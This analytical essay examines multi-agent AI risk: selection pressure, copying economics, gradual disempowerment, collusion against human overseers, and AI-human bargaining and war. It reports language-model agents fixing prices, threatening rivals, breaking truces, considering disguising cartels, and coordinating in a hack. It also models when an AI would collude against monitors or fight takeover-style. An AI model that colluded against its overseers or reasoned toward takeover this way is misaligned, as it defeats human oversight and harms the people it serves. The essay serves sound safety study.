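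Agents could also escape enforcement by leaving. Clark reports that the think tank Forethought has proposed a way to prevent this when civilisation spreads to other stars. Every probe would carry a superintelligence called a nightwatchman, which would stay powerful enough to control the new colony. It would enforce a few basic rules, such as respect for property and a ban on creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and no further probe could leave without a copy of it. But the first settlers would have to choose the rules well, since later generations might be unable to change them. And if every nightwatchman were identical, a single flaw could make them all fail.

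## How competition and copying change the agents

Even when rules affect what agents do, competition still affects which agents exist. If agents that break promises or ignore human interests make more copies of themselves than other agents do, most later agents will resemble them, even if no agent ever changes its goals.

### Selection among software agents

Natural selection doesn't require genes or bodies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

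- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Unequal reproduction: some kinds leave more successors than others.

Suppose half the agents in a population are of type A and leave three successors each, while the other half are of type B and leave two. Type A's share rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten. The Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads, gives the first step directly. If successors inherit the trait exactly, its average changes by

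Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is an agent's number of successors, w̄ is the average of w, and z is 1 for type A and 0 for type B. Here the change is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If all agents were of one type, or all left equally many successors, the covariance would be zero and nothing would change.

Software meets the inheritance condition better than any animal does, because it can be copied exactly. Hendrycks also counts looser forms of inheritance, such as a new model that reuses an older one's training data. Models also reproduce unequally, since companies run more copies of the ones customers want.

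Variation is less certain. Selection can't favour one agent over another among a million identical copies, so the differences have to come from rival developers, users who customise their agents, or what each copy learns. If copying were perfect and the agents learned nothing, selection could only change how common the existing types were.

Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to be extremely fast, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That may overstate the speed, because even if an agent could rewrite itself within a minute, it might take months of real business to show which version does better.

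### What copying does to earnings

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen to wages if workers could copy themselves. His workers were uploads, which are software models of human brains, but most of his reasoning applies to any software worker.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI lawyer each earn $10 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, including the rent on their hardware. One more copy would earn about $9 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will pay to make it. Each new copy competes for work and pushes earnings down slightly. Copying stays profitable until earnings fall to $1 an hour.

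The table assumes that earnings halve whenever the number of copies quadruples. The last column shows the income of whoever owns what the copies need but can't duplicate, such as land. All figures are per hour.

| Copies | Earnings of each copy | Total left after running costs | Income of owners of scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |

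At first, the copies or their owner hold nearly half of the surplus. By the end, total output has grown tenfold, but the owners of scarce inputs hold all of the surplus. If computing hardware is also scarce, its rent will rise and its owners will take a share too.

A single owner of all the copies would stop at 25,000, because that number leaves the most money in total after running costs. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying for this reason. But limiting copies works only if nobody else can supply an equally good lawyer, and rival developers probably could. Even if most agents refuse to work for so little, one capable agent that accepts is enough to push pay down, and its copies may then make up a large fraction of all lawyers.

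Earnings would also have to cover training, but many copies can share that cost. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson put the wage at the cost of hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to attract a competitor. If training costs 1 million and 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds only 0.1 to the hourly wage.

Bostrom's book reaches a similar conclusion about AIs in general. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 17*, human wages would fall to about the price of a machine substitute, and all income would go to capital, which includes the AIs. This assumes cheap substitutes, little regulation and strong property rights. Humans who managed to keep their capital could become very rich.

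Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first raise human wages by complementing human work, then lower them by taking over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress could keep wages up for a while, but that land and energy will probably become the main constraints in the long run because investment can't expand them.

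### Agents that spend on something other than growth

An agent whose earnings barely cover its costs can afford little besides staying in business. Hanson expects selection to eliminate "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute proportionally to long-term productivity. Agents that copy themselves just because they like having copies would also eventually lose out to rivals that invest the same money more profitably.

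How quickly competition eliminates activities that don't help an agent grow depends on how much they cost. Suppose two agents each own half of a society's wealth and earn a 10% return each year. One reinvests all of its return, while the other spends part of its return on its own goals.

| Part of return spent | Share of wealth after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 39% |
| 10% | 29% | 1% |
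| 50% | 0.9% | Almost nothing |

Goals that require little spending can therefore survive for centuries. Even as its share falls, the agent that spends 10% becomes about 5,500 times richer over a century. But a much richer rival could outbid it for land and energy, or overpower it.

Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a copy costs 10 to make and has a 10% chance of earning 200; otherwise it runs out of money and gets deleted. An agent that makes 100 such copies spends 1,000 and earns 2,000 on average, while about 90 of the copies die. An agent that dreads these deaths will not make the copies, so its family will grow more slowly than that of an agent that regards a deleted copy as a few lost memories. Investors would speed up the change by lending to the agents whose values made them most likely to repay.

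Giving every new agent resources from a common pool could make crowding worse, because the agents that copy themselves most would claim most of the pool, and the population would grow until resources ran short. *Superintelligence 17* notes that requiring parents to provide for their own offspring would avoid this.

### Whether selection favours selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others. They needn't intend this, any more than a parasite does. His premises are that competition will have more influence than developers' safety measures over which AIs spread, and that the AIs that spread best will be selfish.

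In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable, so it will tend to do better. Similarly, an AI that is easy to switch off will probably not last as long as one its users can't manage without.

The second premise depends on who decides which agents get copied. A 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* argues that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's book considers a similar possibility for AI workers, that selection might produce minds that enjoy living much like slaves. Humans have bred dogs for obedience in much the same way. If buyers reward obedience, competition could make agents more docile rather than less.

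But buyers can reward only the behavior they see, and Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Selection for obedience therefore works only as well as people can check for it, and checking would be hard with superintelligences. An obedient agent could also do great harm if its owner were ruthless.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that language models lack the drives for self-preservation and competition that evolution gave to animals, and take their goals from users' prompts. This is a good reason not to assume that today's models have such drives, but it gives weaker support to the idea that selection could never produce them, or behaviour that looks the same from outside.

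Competition can also favour cooperation. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, simulated selection favoured cooperation when agents had repeated dealings, a mediator or a contract, but not without one of these. Trivedi and colleagues think cooperation will often fail to evolve among AI agents because developers can make the agents too hard to identify and punish, by retraining them or deploying them through shell companies that hide who is responsible. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore needs a third premise, that nobody builds institutions strong enough to make selfishness unprofitable.

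### Competition that no single agent controls

Competition could lead to disaster even without an especially selfish agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person alone.

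Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that let it make more of their decisions become faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies start to mine, build and manufacture for one another, until they can operate without anyone else. Each roughly aims to maximise production, but its real objective is whatever training happened to leave in its software. Regulators struggle to prove harm because consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies don't serve them, they depend on those companies for basic needs. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to live.

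In one variation, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because every version has the same pressure to produce faster. Making one company's AI safe would not prevent that ending, since a less careful company could take over its role. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each agent.

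This story holds only if three things are true. Automation must give companies such an advantage that cautious ones can't survive. Governments must fail to agree on common limits, for example because countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries feel forced to loosen theirs. And the companies' objectives must leave out human survival, or their owners must be unable to stop them.

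A review posted with the essay questions the first of these because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. The third is also debatable, since owners need oxygen too. But if each company causes only a small part of the damage, an owner who shuts one down bears the whole cost and barely improves the air.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control permanently even if AI improves slowly and AIs never coordinate to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

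In the United States, pay for labour has long been about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, most of which they earn by working. If AIs did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would produce what its new owners wanted. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to oppose laws that protect human jobs, and become even richer as a result.

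People's abilities would probably decline too. Workers have little reason to learn a skill that AI will soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes AI more necessary. Trivedi and colleagues imagine junior radiologists who learn from AI annotations while senior ones lose the ability to work without AI because they stop practicing. Over time, fewer doctors can spot the errors the AI misses.

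This account depends on three demanding assumptions, though it doesn't require selfish AIs or a sudden leap in capability. First, AI must replace nearly all human work, not just make people more productive. Second, institutions must serve people largely because they depend on them, and not mainly because of law, habit or conviction. Third, the pressures on the economy, politics and culture must reinforce one another faster than people can correct them.

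The premise about institutions is the hardest to test, because every society so far has depended on human work. Oil states are only a rough comparison, since they still need workers and soldiers. Many of them give their citizens little say in government, but Norway has stayed democratic.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment, for example, might cause so much unrest that governments halt AI development before humans lose their influence. However, an interruption would only delay the process unless it lasted or led to better institutions.

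### Optimising against a world that reacts

Competition can also go wrong because developers mostly train agents against a fixed world, while the real one adapts to them. Trivedi and colleagues define the gap between training and deployment as

Gap = J_train − J_deploy,

where J_train is the agent's expected performance in the world of the past data, and J_deploy is its performance after others have responded. Optimisation is self-undermining when a change that increases the first reduces the second.

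For example, phantom bookings by the rival booking systems in San Francisco look profitable in the past data, but once the systems rely on them, restaurants overbook and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand.

Suppose that every ten phantom bookings gain a system's own users two seats, but that the overbooking they provoke takes three seats from diners, spread evenly over the users of all three systems. The past data were collected before anyone reacted, so 100 phantom bookings appear to gain 20 seats. Once restaurants overbook and both rivals also make 100 phantom bookings each, each system's users gain 20 seats but lose 30, leaving them 10 seats worse off. The gap between the apparent and actual results is 20 − (−10) = 30 seats.

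Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when the agent exploits a pattern that lasts only while others don't change their behaviour, the others respond in their own best interest, and their responses hurt the agent by more than it gains directly. The proof doesn't cover responses that help the agent, as when partners offer better terms to one that has been reliable. The problem should get worse as agents become more capable, because more thorough exploitation gives others a stronger reason to adapt.

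Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how others would respond, because nobody has data on a world that contains such an agent, and because others will respond to its predictions too. An agent that kept learning after deployment would notice that its users were losing seats, but that might not be enough to make it stop. If one booking system stopped while its rivals continued, its users would give up 20 seats and get only 10 back. Even a system that understood the situation perfectly would therefore continue, unless it could make an agreement with the others.

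### Whether agents could keep their goals

Agents that foresaw these pressures might try to protect their goals by copying them exactly. This would stop a family's goals from drifting, and Hanson expects uploads to pass on their values far more reliably than human parents do. But it wouldn't stop one family from outgrowing another. If one of a thousand families cared only about growth, exact copying would preserve that goal as well as any other. Agents also need to improve to stay competitive, and a redesigned successor may not keep its maker's goals as reliably as a copy would.

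An agreement to limit growth or a singleton could end the race. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination would stop natural selection, though he calls the amount needed unprecedented. The agreement would need to cover almost everyone. If all but one agent limited their growth to 5% a year, an agent that started with 1% of the wealth and grew by 10% a year would own about half of it after a century. Its growth would be hard to hide for that long, so the others would have time to act, provided they could still enforce the limit. They would have much less time if wealth doubled every month.

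Patience may be a better defence against selection, because it doesn't need anyone else's consent. An agent whose goal can wait, such as filling a distant galaxy with forests, has the same reason to invest everything now as an agent that only wants to grow. Selection eliminates agents that spend their resources early, but it favours neither of these two while both are saving.

It is hard to know when to stop saving. An agent that starts planting forests while its rivals are still growing will fall behind them. It can safely begin once there is nothing left to claim and its property is secure. If rivals can still take what it owns, it may have to keep putting resources into defence indefinitely.

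Some goals can't be postponed. An agent that cares about the humans alive today has to support them throughout the competition. If this takes only 1% of its return, the agent keeps most of its share of wealth for centuries. Letting humans approve its decisions could slow its growth far more, because it would have to act at human speed. If that halved its growth rate, a rival that started with equal wealth and grew at the full rate would own 99% of their combined wealth after a hundred years.

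## Whether rival agents would check one another or collude

If superintelligences have different goals, each may gain by exposing what the others are doing, and humans could rely on them to police one another. But the agents might gain even more if they all kept quiet and shared what they took from humans.

### The case for mutual checking

The engineer Eric Drexler argued for mutual checking in 2022 and restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). His design splits each large task among several AI systems. Some compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan with the critics' advice. Specialised agents then compete to carry out the steps reliably and within budget, while other systems monitor the work and report to humans.

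A system that hid something harmful in its plan would need every critic to let it pass. Drexler lists conditions that make this kind of collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| The scheme survives some refusals | One refusal ruins the scheme |
| Similar histories and objectives | Varied histories and opposed objectives |
| Any agent can talk to any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
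| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly can't see |
| Every agent knows the situation | Agents know little about the situation |

He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions on the right. For example, varied systems produce better proposals and catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats every question as new gives more stable results.

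Drexler's argument has three main premises. Developers must be able to control what the systems know and whom they can talk to. The systems must differ enough that at least one will refuse to collude. Humans must be able to tell sound criticism from bogus criticism. A single reliable arrangement of this kind would be enough to refute the claim that superintelligences inevitably collude.

However, he is mainly thinking of systems that answer questions, which are very different from agents that own resources and deal with one another for years. A society of superintelligences would probably have several of the conditions on the left. The repeated dealings and visible records that help agents keep honest bargains also help them keep a conspiracy going.

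### The case for collusion

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as the natural equilibrium in a world of 20 superintelligences with different utility functions. They could tell which of them would keep a bargain by reasoning about each other's code. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, so they couldn't take part.

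In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design for humans. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has much more to gain from approving the design than from exposing it. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants.

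This argument assumes that the agents can verify each other's commitments, and that their ambitions are so large that humans can't offer them anything better than a share of the universe. Their goals don't have to be similar, as long as there is some outcome that both prefer to obeying humans. Almost any two goals meet that condition unless they are exactly opposite. If one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, no deal could benefit both. Developers could try to create such pairs, but trained agents often fail to adopt the goals that their training rewards.

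Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly describing different systems. But Yudkowsky also thinks capable enough agents could coordinate by reasoning about each other's likely code, even without seeing it. If so, limiting their communication might not be enough to prevent collusion. Drexler's other conditions would make such guesses less reliable, since an agent that knows little about its critics, and has reason to think they are unlike it, can't be confident that all of them will collude.

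### What an informer would gain

A simple model shows how the number of agents matters. Suppose n agents could take something worth 100 from humans and split it equally, but the scheme fails if any of them informs. Humans pay a reward of 20, shared among all who inform. Agents that stay silent get nothing if the scheme fails.

If all the others stay silent, an agent in a group of n gets 100/n by staying silent too, or 20 by informing. With two agents, it gets 50 by staying silent, so an agent that trusts its partner will do so. With 20 agents, it gets only 5, so informing is better. Informing is also better if another agent informs, because part of the reward is better than nothing. For informing to be the best choice even when an agent is sure the others will stay silent, the reward must exceed 50 with two agents but only 5 with 20.

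The table shows what happens if agents are less sure of each other, assuming each other agent has an independent 90% chance of staying silent.

| | 2 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share if everyone stays silent | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that all the others stay silent | 90% | 14% |
| Average payoff from silence | 45 | 0.7 |
| Average payoff from informing | 19 | 8.8 |

Collusion is harder with more agents, because each gets a smaller share of the gains and more of them could inform on the others. It is easiest when one AI checks a single other AI, as in Yudkowsky's example.

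Correlated decisions can overturn this result. The game with 20 agents is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 5 if all stay silent and 1 if all inform. If they are copies that will all make the same choice, those are the only two possible outcomes, and an agent that reasons this way will stay silent. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose there is a chance c that all the others will do whatever one agent does, and that otherwise they decide independently, as in the table. Silence is then better if c is above about 67%.

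An agent that treats the others' choices as fixed would inform on them, however similar they were to it. But most of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with a player they believed to be very similar to themselves, and gave the similarity as their reason.

Humans could counter the correlation by paying each informer the full 20. If all 20 agents informed, each would get 20 instead of the 5 they could get by staying silent. Humans would pay 400 in total, which might still be worthwhile if the scheme would have taken everything they had. The policy wouldn't stop two perfectly correlated agents, since each could get 50 by staying silent.

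### Trust, goals and credible reports

The model assumes that colluders share the proceeds as agreed. But one of two partners might take everything once humans could no longer interfere. If each thinks it has only a 30% chance of receiving its agreed 50, silence is worth at most 15, and both should inform. Verified agreements would remove this doubt, which is why Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on agents being able to read each other's code. Partners that could merge into a shared successor also wouldn't need to trust each other afterwards.

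The reward has a similar problem. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would value a twentieth of the universe far more than anything humans could give it today. Humans could promise it a share of the future instead, but it would have to believe that they or their descendants would keep the promise.

Humans must also believe the informer. If they act on a true report only a fifth of the time, a lone informer among 20 agents can expect a reward of 4, less than its share of 5. But if they reward accusations without checking them, agents will make false ones. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about checking because he thinks any plan powerful enough to make the world safe from AI would be beyond human understanding. The critics Drexler proposes could help by pointing to a specific flaw, which is often easier to confirm than to find. That works for errors in calculations, but probably less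 well for claims about how a whole society would react to a plan.

An agent that shares human values would report collusion to humans even without a reward. A group of 20 agents is far more likely to include such an agent if its members were trained independently than if they are all copies of one model. Agents that could read each other's minds might exclude an honest agent from their plans, but they couldn't if humans had made it one of the critics who must approve the plan.

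### Price-fixing among language models

The evidence on collusion so far comes mainly from markets. The software at German petrol stations and the simple learning programs in earlier simulations could only set prices, while language models can also make proposals, promises and threats.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, if the game is played once, the price falls to about 10, because each seller can win all the customers by slightly undercutting the others.

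When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since competition would also lead sellers to charge the same price, though one close to cost.

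Repeated play makes such a cartel stable even though each member is tempted to cheat. Suppose three sellers agree to charge 14 and share 30 customers, so that each earns 40 a round. A seller that undercut the others by a penny would earn almost 120 once, then nothing in the price war that followed. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of another round is at least about 67%. That threshold rises to about 88% with eight sellers and 95% with 20, so larger cartels are harder to sustain, as in the informer model. Anthropic's experiment shows that current models can form cartels of up to eight members, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they succeed.

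In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location, and each tries to make as much money as possible. They can email each other, trade, and report one another for unfair behaviour. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished last despite starting cartels. A cartel that leaves out one seller is weak when most customers buy the cheapest drink, because the outsider can undercut it.

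In a separate set of simulations, Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and the share that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

### Cartel members that cheat

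In a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle. If every customer bought the cheapest drink, Sol would sell three times as many bottles as with an equal share of the market, and its profit would almost triple until the others reacted.

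According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 took part in schemes to coordinate prices, some of which it had proposed, and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

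These betrayals fit Drexler's view that collusion is fragile when agents can't bind themselves to an agreement. But the agents cheated to win their partners' customers, not to protect the public. An agent that breaks a truce to sell more drinks might still stay silent about a scheme against its human overseers if it gained less by reporting it. And Sol's trick wouldn't have worked on superintelligences that could verify each other's commitments.

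### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes an attempt to correct this kind of behaviour. Training for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had focused partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it omitted that training from Opus 4.8.

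The new model, Opus 4.8, was more honest but worse at business. In a version of the simulation without rival AI sellers, both models started with $500 and ran a vending machine for a year at their highest reasoning effort. Opus 4.7 ended with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Removing the training may not explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 also reasoned at greater length, which may have made it lose track of earlier events more often, and it earned $5,787 at lower effort.

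Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case, it wondered whether another agent might report it, decided that the rules allowed coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against sellers that didn't keep to the agreed price. Anderson therefore overstates the change in cartel behavior when he writes, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), that Claude's lying, cartels and threats disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

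Opus 4.8 turned down another scheme because it seemed "risky and probably against the rules". The older Sonnet 4.5 had refused, on ethical grounds, to collude. An agent that refuses because it fears being caught behaves much like the agents in the informer model, so a credible threat of exposure should deter it, but it will be less cautious where it expects no one to report it.

The comparison between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests that training can change how readily agents collude, and that what agents learn from competing can have unwanted side effects. However, the models may differ in other ways that affected the results. Drexler's design needs agents that rivals cannot easily fool, but training for this seems to have also made one model more willing to deceive others.

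### From prices to oversight

Collusion on prices is weak evidence that agents would collude against human oversight. A pricing game gives sellers a common interest in high prices, while developers can reward a critic for finding faults in other agents' work. A price is also a single number that everyone can see, so colluders can easily agree on it and spot cheating immediately. Agents hiding a flawed plan would have to give consistent answers to questions they couldn't foresee, and they might never learn which of them had reported it.

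The experiments may also make models look more willing to collude than they would be if real people could suffer. The agents had instructions to make money, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often knew they were in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify what they did. On the other hand, the possible gains were tiny compared with what superintelligences might gain by escaping human control.

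Real security incidents in which agents coordinated provide more direct evidence, though the agents were not appointed to check one another. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, some continued partly because others were already taking part. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of them tried to stop or report the rest. He adds that an agent was unlikely to come across the others' messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that could have reported the hack were mostly those already inclined to join it. He warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a certain situation, other copies are likely to do the same. In the informer model, this kind of correlation makes the reward ineffective.

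By contrast, in the Google DeepMind experiment with maths problems, most of the agents that knew about the cheating objected to it, even though all the agents ran on the same model. Many of the objectors would have been useful informers if anyone had been reading their reports. Agents had no reward for informing in either case, so neither case shows how large a reward it would take to get members to inform on a group that had decided to keep quiet.

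## What place humans would have among stronger agents

Humans can't count on rival superintelligences to police one another, so stronger agents would need some other reason to leave humans alone. Law, trade and alliances might each provide one.

### Law instead of shared values

In a 2009 blog post, Hanson argued that humans should care more about whether AIs keep the law than about whether they share human values. He compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees want low prices, pleasant company and protection from theft and violence, and care little about what the locals believe or whether anyone there would hire them. Humans among far more capable AIs would similarly have little to offer as workers but would have savings to live on. If they kept 1% of an economy that grew a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as the whole economy is worth today.

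Hanson's key premise is that the AIs would use the same law with humans as with each other. They would then have their own reasons to maintain it, and robbing humans would weaken a system that protects everyone. Wei Dai replied that AIs that could merge wouldn't need law at all. Even AIs that did need law might not extend it to humans, just as humans legally protect each other's homes but clear forests that animals live in.

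Excluding one group can harm others too, but that harm doesn't always prevent the exclusion. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to its victims couldn't recover their loans, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. Hanson's argument would predict this damage to trade, yet the Inquisition carried on.

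Weaker AIs might defend humans' property if they feared that their own would be taken next. However, AIs can easily tell humans apart from other AIs, so they could agree to rob only humans. Humans would probably be safer if their property were hard to separate from that of AIs, for instance because they owned shares in companies that many AIs relied on. Humans can therefore retire comfortably only if AIs still need property law, that law covers humans, and someone strong enough will enforce it for them.

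### Rights that give AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a stake in human law. An AI is currently its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that expects this has little to lose by fighting, so threats of punishment won't deter it.

They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. An "attack" means permanently disabling the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down. The humans' payoff is listed first in each pair of payoffs.

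| Before rights | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. A right not to be deleted is not a reliable solution either, because it benefits AIs only at humans' expense. Suppose humans exploit AIs that obey them, but treat them well enough to prevent a revolt. Humans must give up more than 1000 of the value they get from exploitation, or the AIs will prefer to attack. Humans must also keep more than 3000, or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if exploitation starts out worth 5000 to humans, but not if it starts out worth 3999.

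Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, such as exchanging a vaccine design for computing time, and courts could enforce each one. If each side gains 3 from every trade, 1,667 trades are worth more to it than a successful attack.

| After rights | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
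| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Once AIs have the rights they need to trade with humans, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. If trading would eventually give each side a payoff of 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. With a payoff of 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to signal that humans intend to trade.

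The model leaves out the possibility that agents value later gains less. A small discount would just increase the number of trades needed, which Salib and Goldstein think is the general effect of discounting, but with a larger discount no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3000. For the series to be worth more than 5000, the discount must be below 0.06% per trade, or about 20% a year if the two sides trade once a day.

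The model also gives a player who attacks after many trades the same total of 5000, but a real attacker would also keep its gains from those trades. Only the loss of future trades can deter it, so an AI that expects to have no further use for humans may attack however much it has already gained from them.

The risk of being shut down could matter more to an AI than trade with humans. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 in each period and discounts the future by 1% per period. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating has an expected value of about 50. Taking over is worth 99 minus the losses from fighting, so the AI will fight unless those losses are more than about 49.

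Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would have reason to attempt one only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if fighting had no other downside. Trade could also prevent a fight, but only if it nearly doubled the AI's reward. If humans could credibly promise never to shut the AI down, it would have no reason to fight in this model, but humans would have given up their main means of control.

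Trade seems to make peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had roughly equal abilities, whereas superintelligences would be more capable than humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work.

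Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humans but would risk a lot by trying. The danger is that these AIs would use their earnings to become much stronger, so the proposal would forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight and would give them no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. These rules might keep the peace for some years, but only while humans could still enforce them.

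### War between AIs and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He expects the model's two main causes of war, private information and promises that nobody can enforce, to be worse between humans and AIs than between states.

The two sides might badly misjudge each other's strength. States can study past wars, but humans and AIs have never fought one, and an AI's test scores don't reveal how well it would fight. Humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile. Suppose humans are certain of winning, while the AIs put their own chance at 60%. In Goldstein's version of the model, the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy, so together the two sides expect to win 160% of what is left. A deal is then possible only if war would destroy more than 37.5% of what they are fighting over. Superintelligences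 might estimate the odds very accurately, but that wouldn't help if humans didn't believe them.

Promises between humans and AIs would be hard to trust because the AIs' power could grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rivals can often reach a bargain despite a shift in power if the shift is gradual. Some compromises would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AIs in every later dispute, and letting the AIs improve themselves would weaken humans in the same way. Goldstein compares such concessions to the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a military advantage to whichever side held it.

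Even sides that go to war usually limit it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do so using focal points, obvious places to stop such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same. This works best when both have similar things to lose, but AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory. Biological weapons would kill humans and leave AIs unharmed, so an agreement to ban them would protect only the humans.

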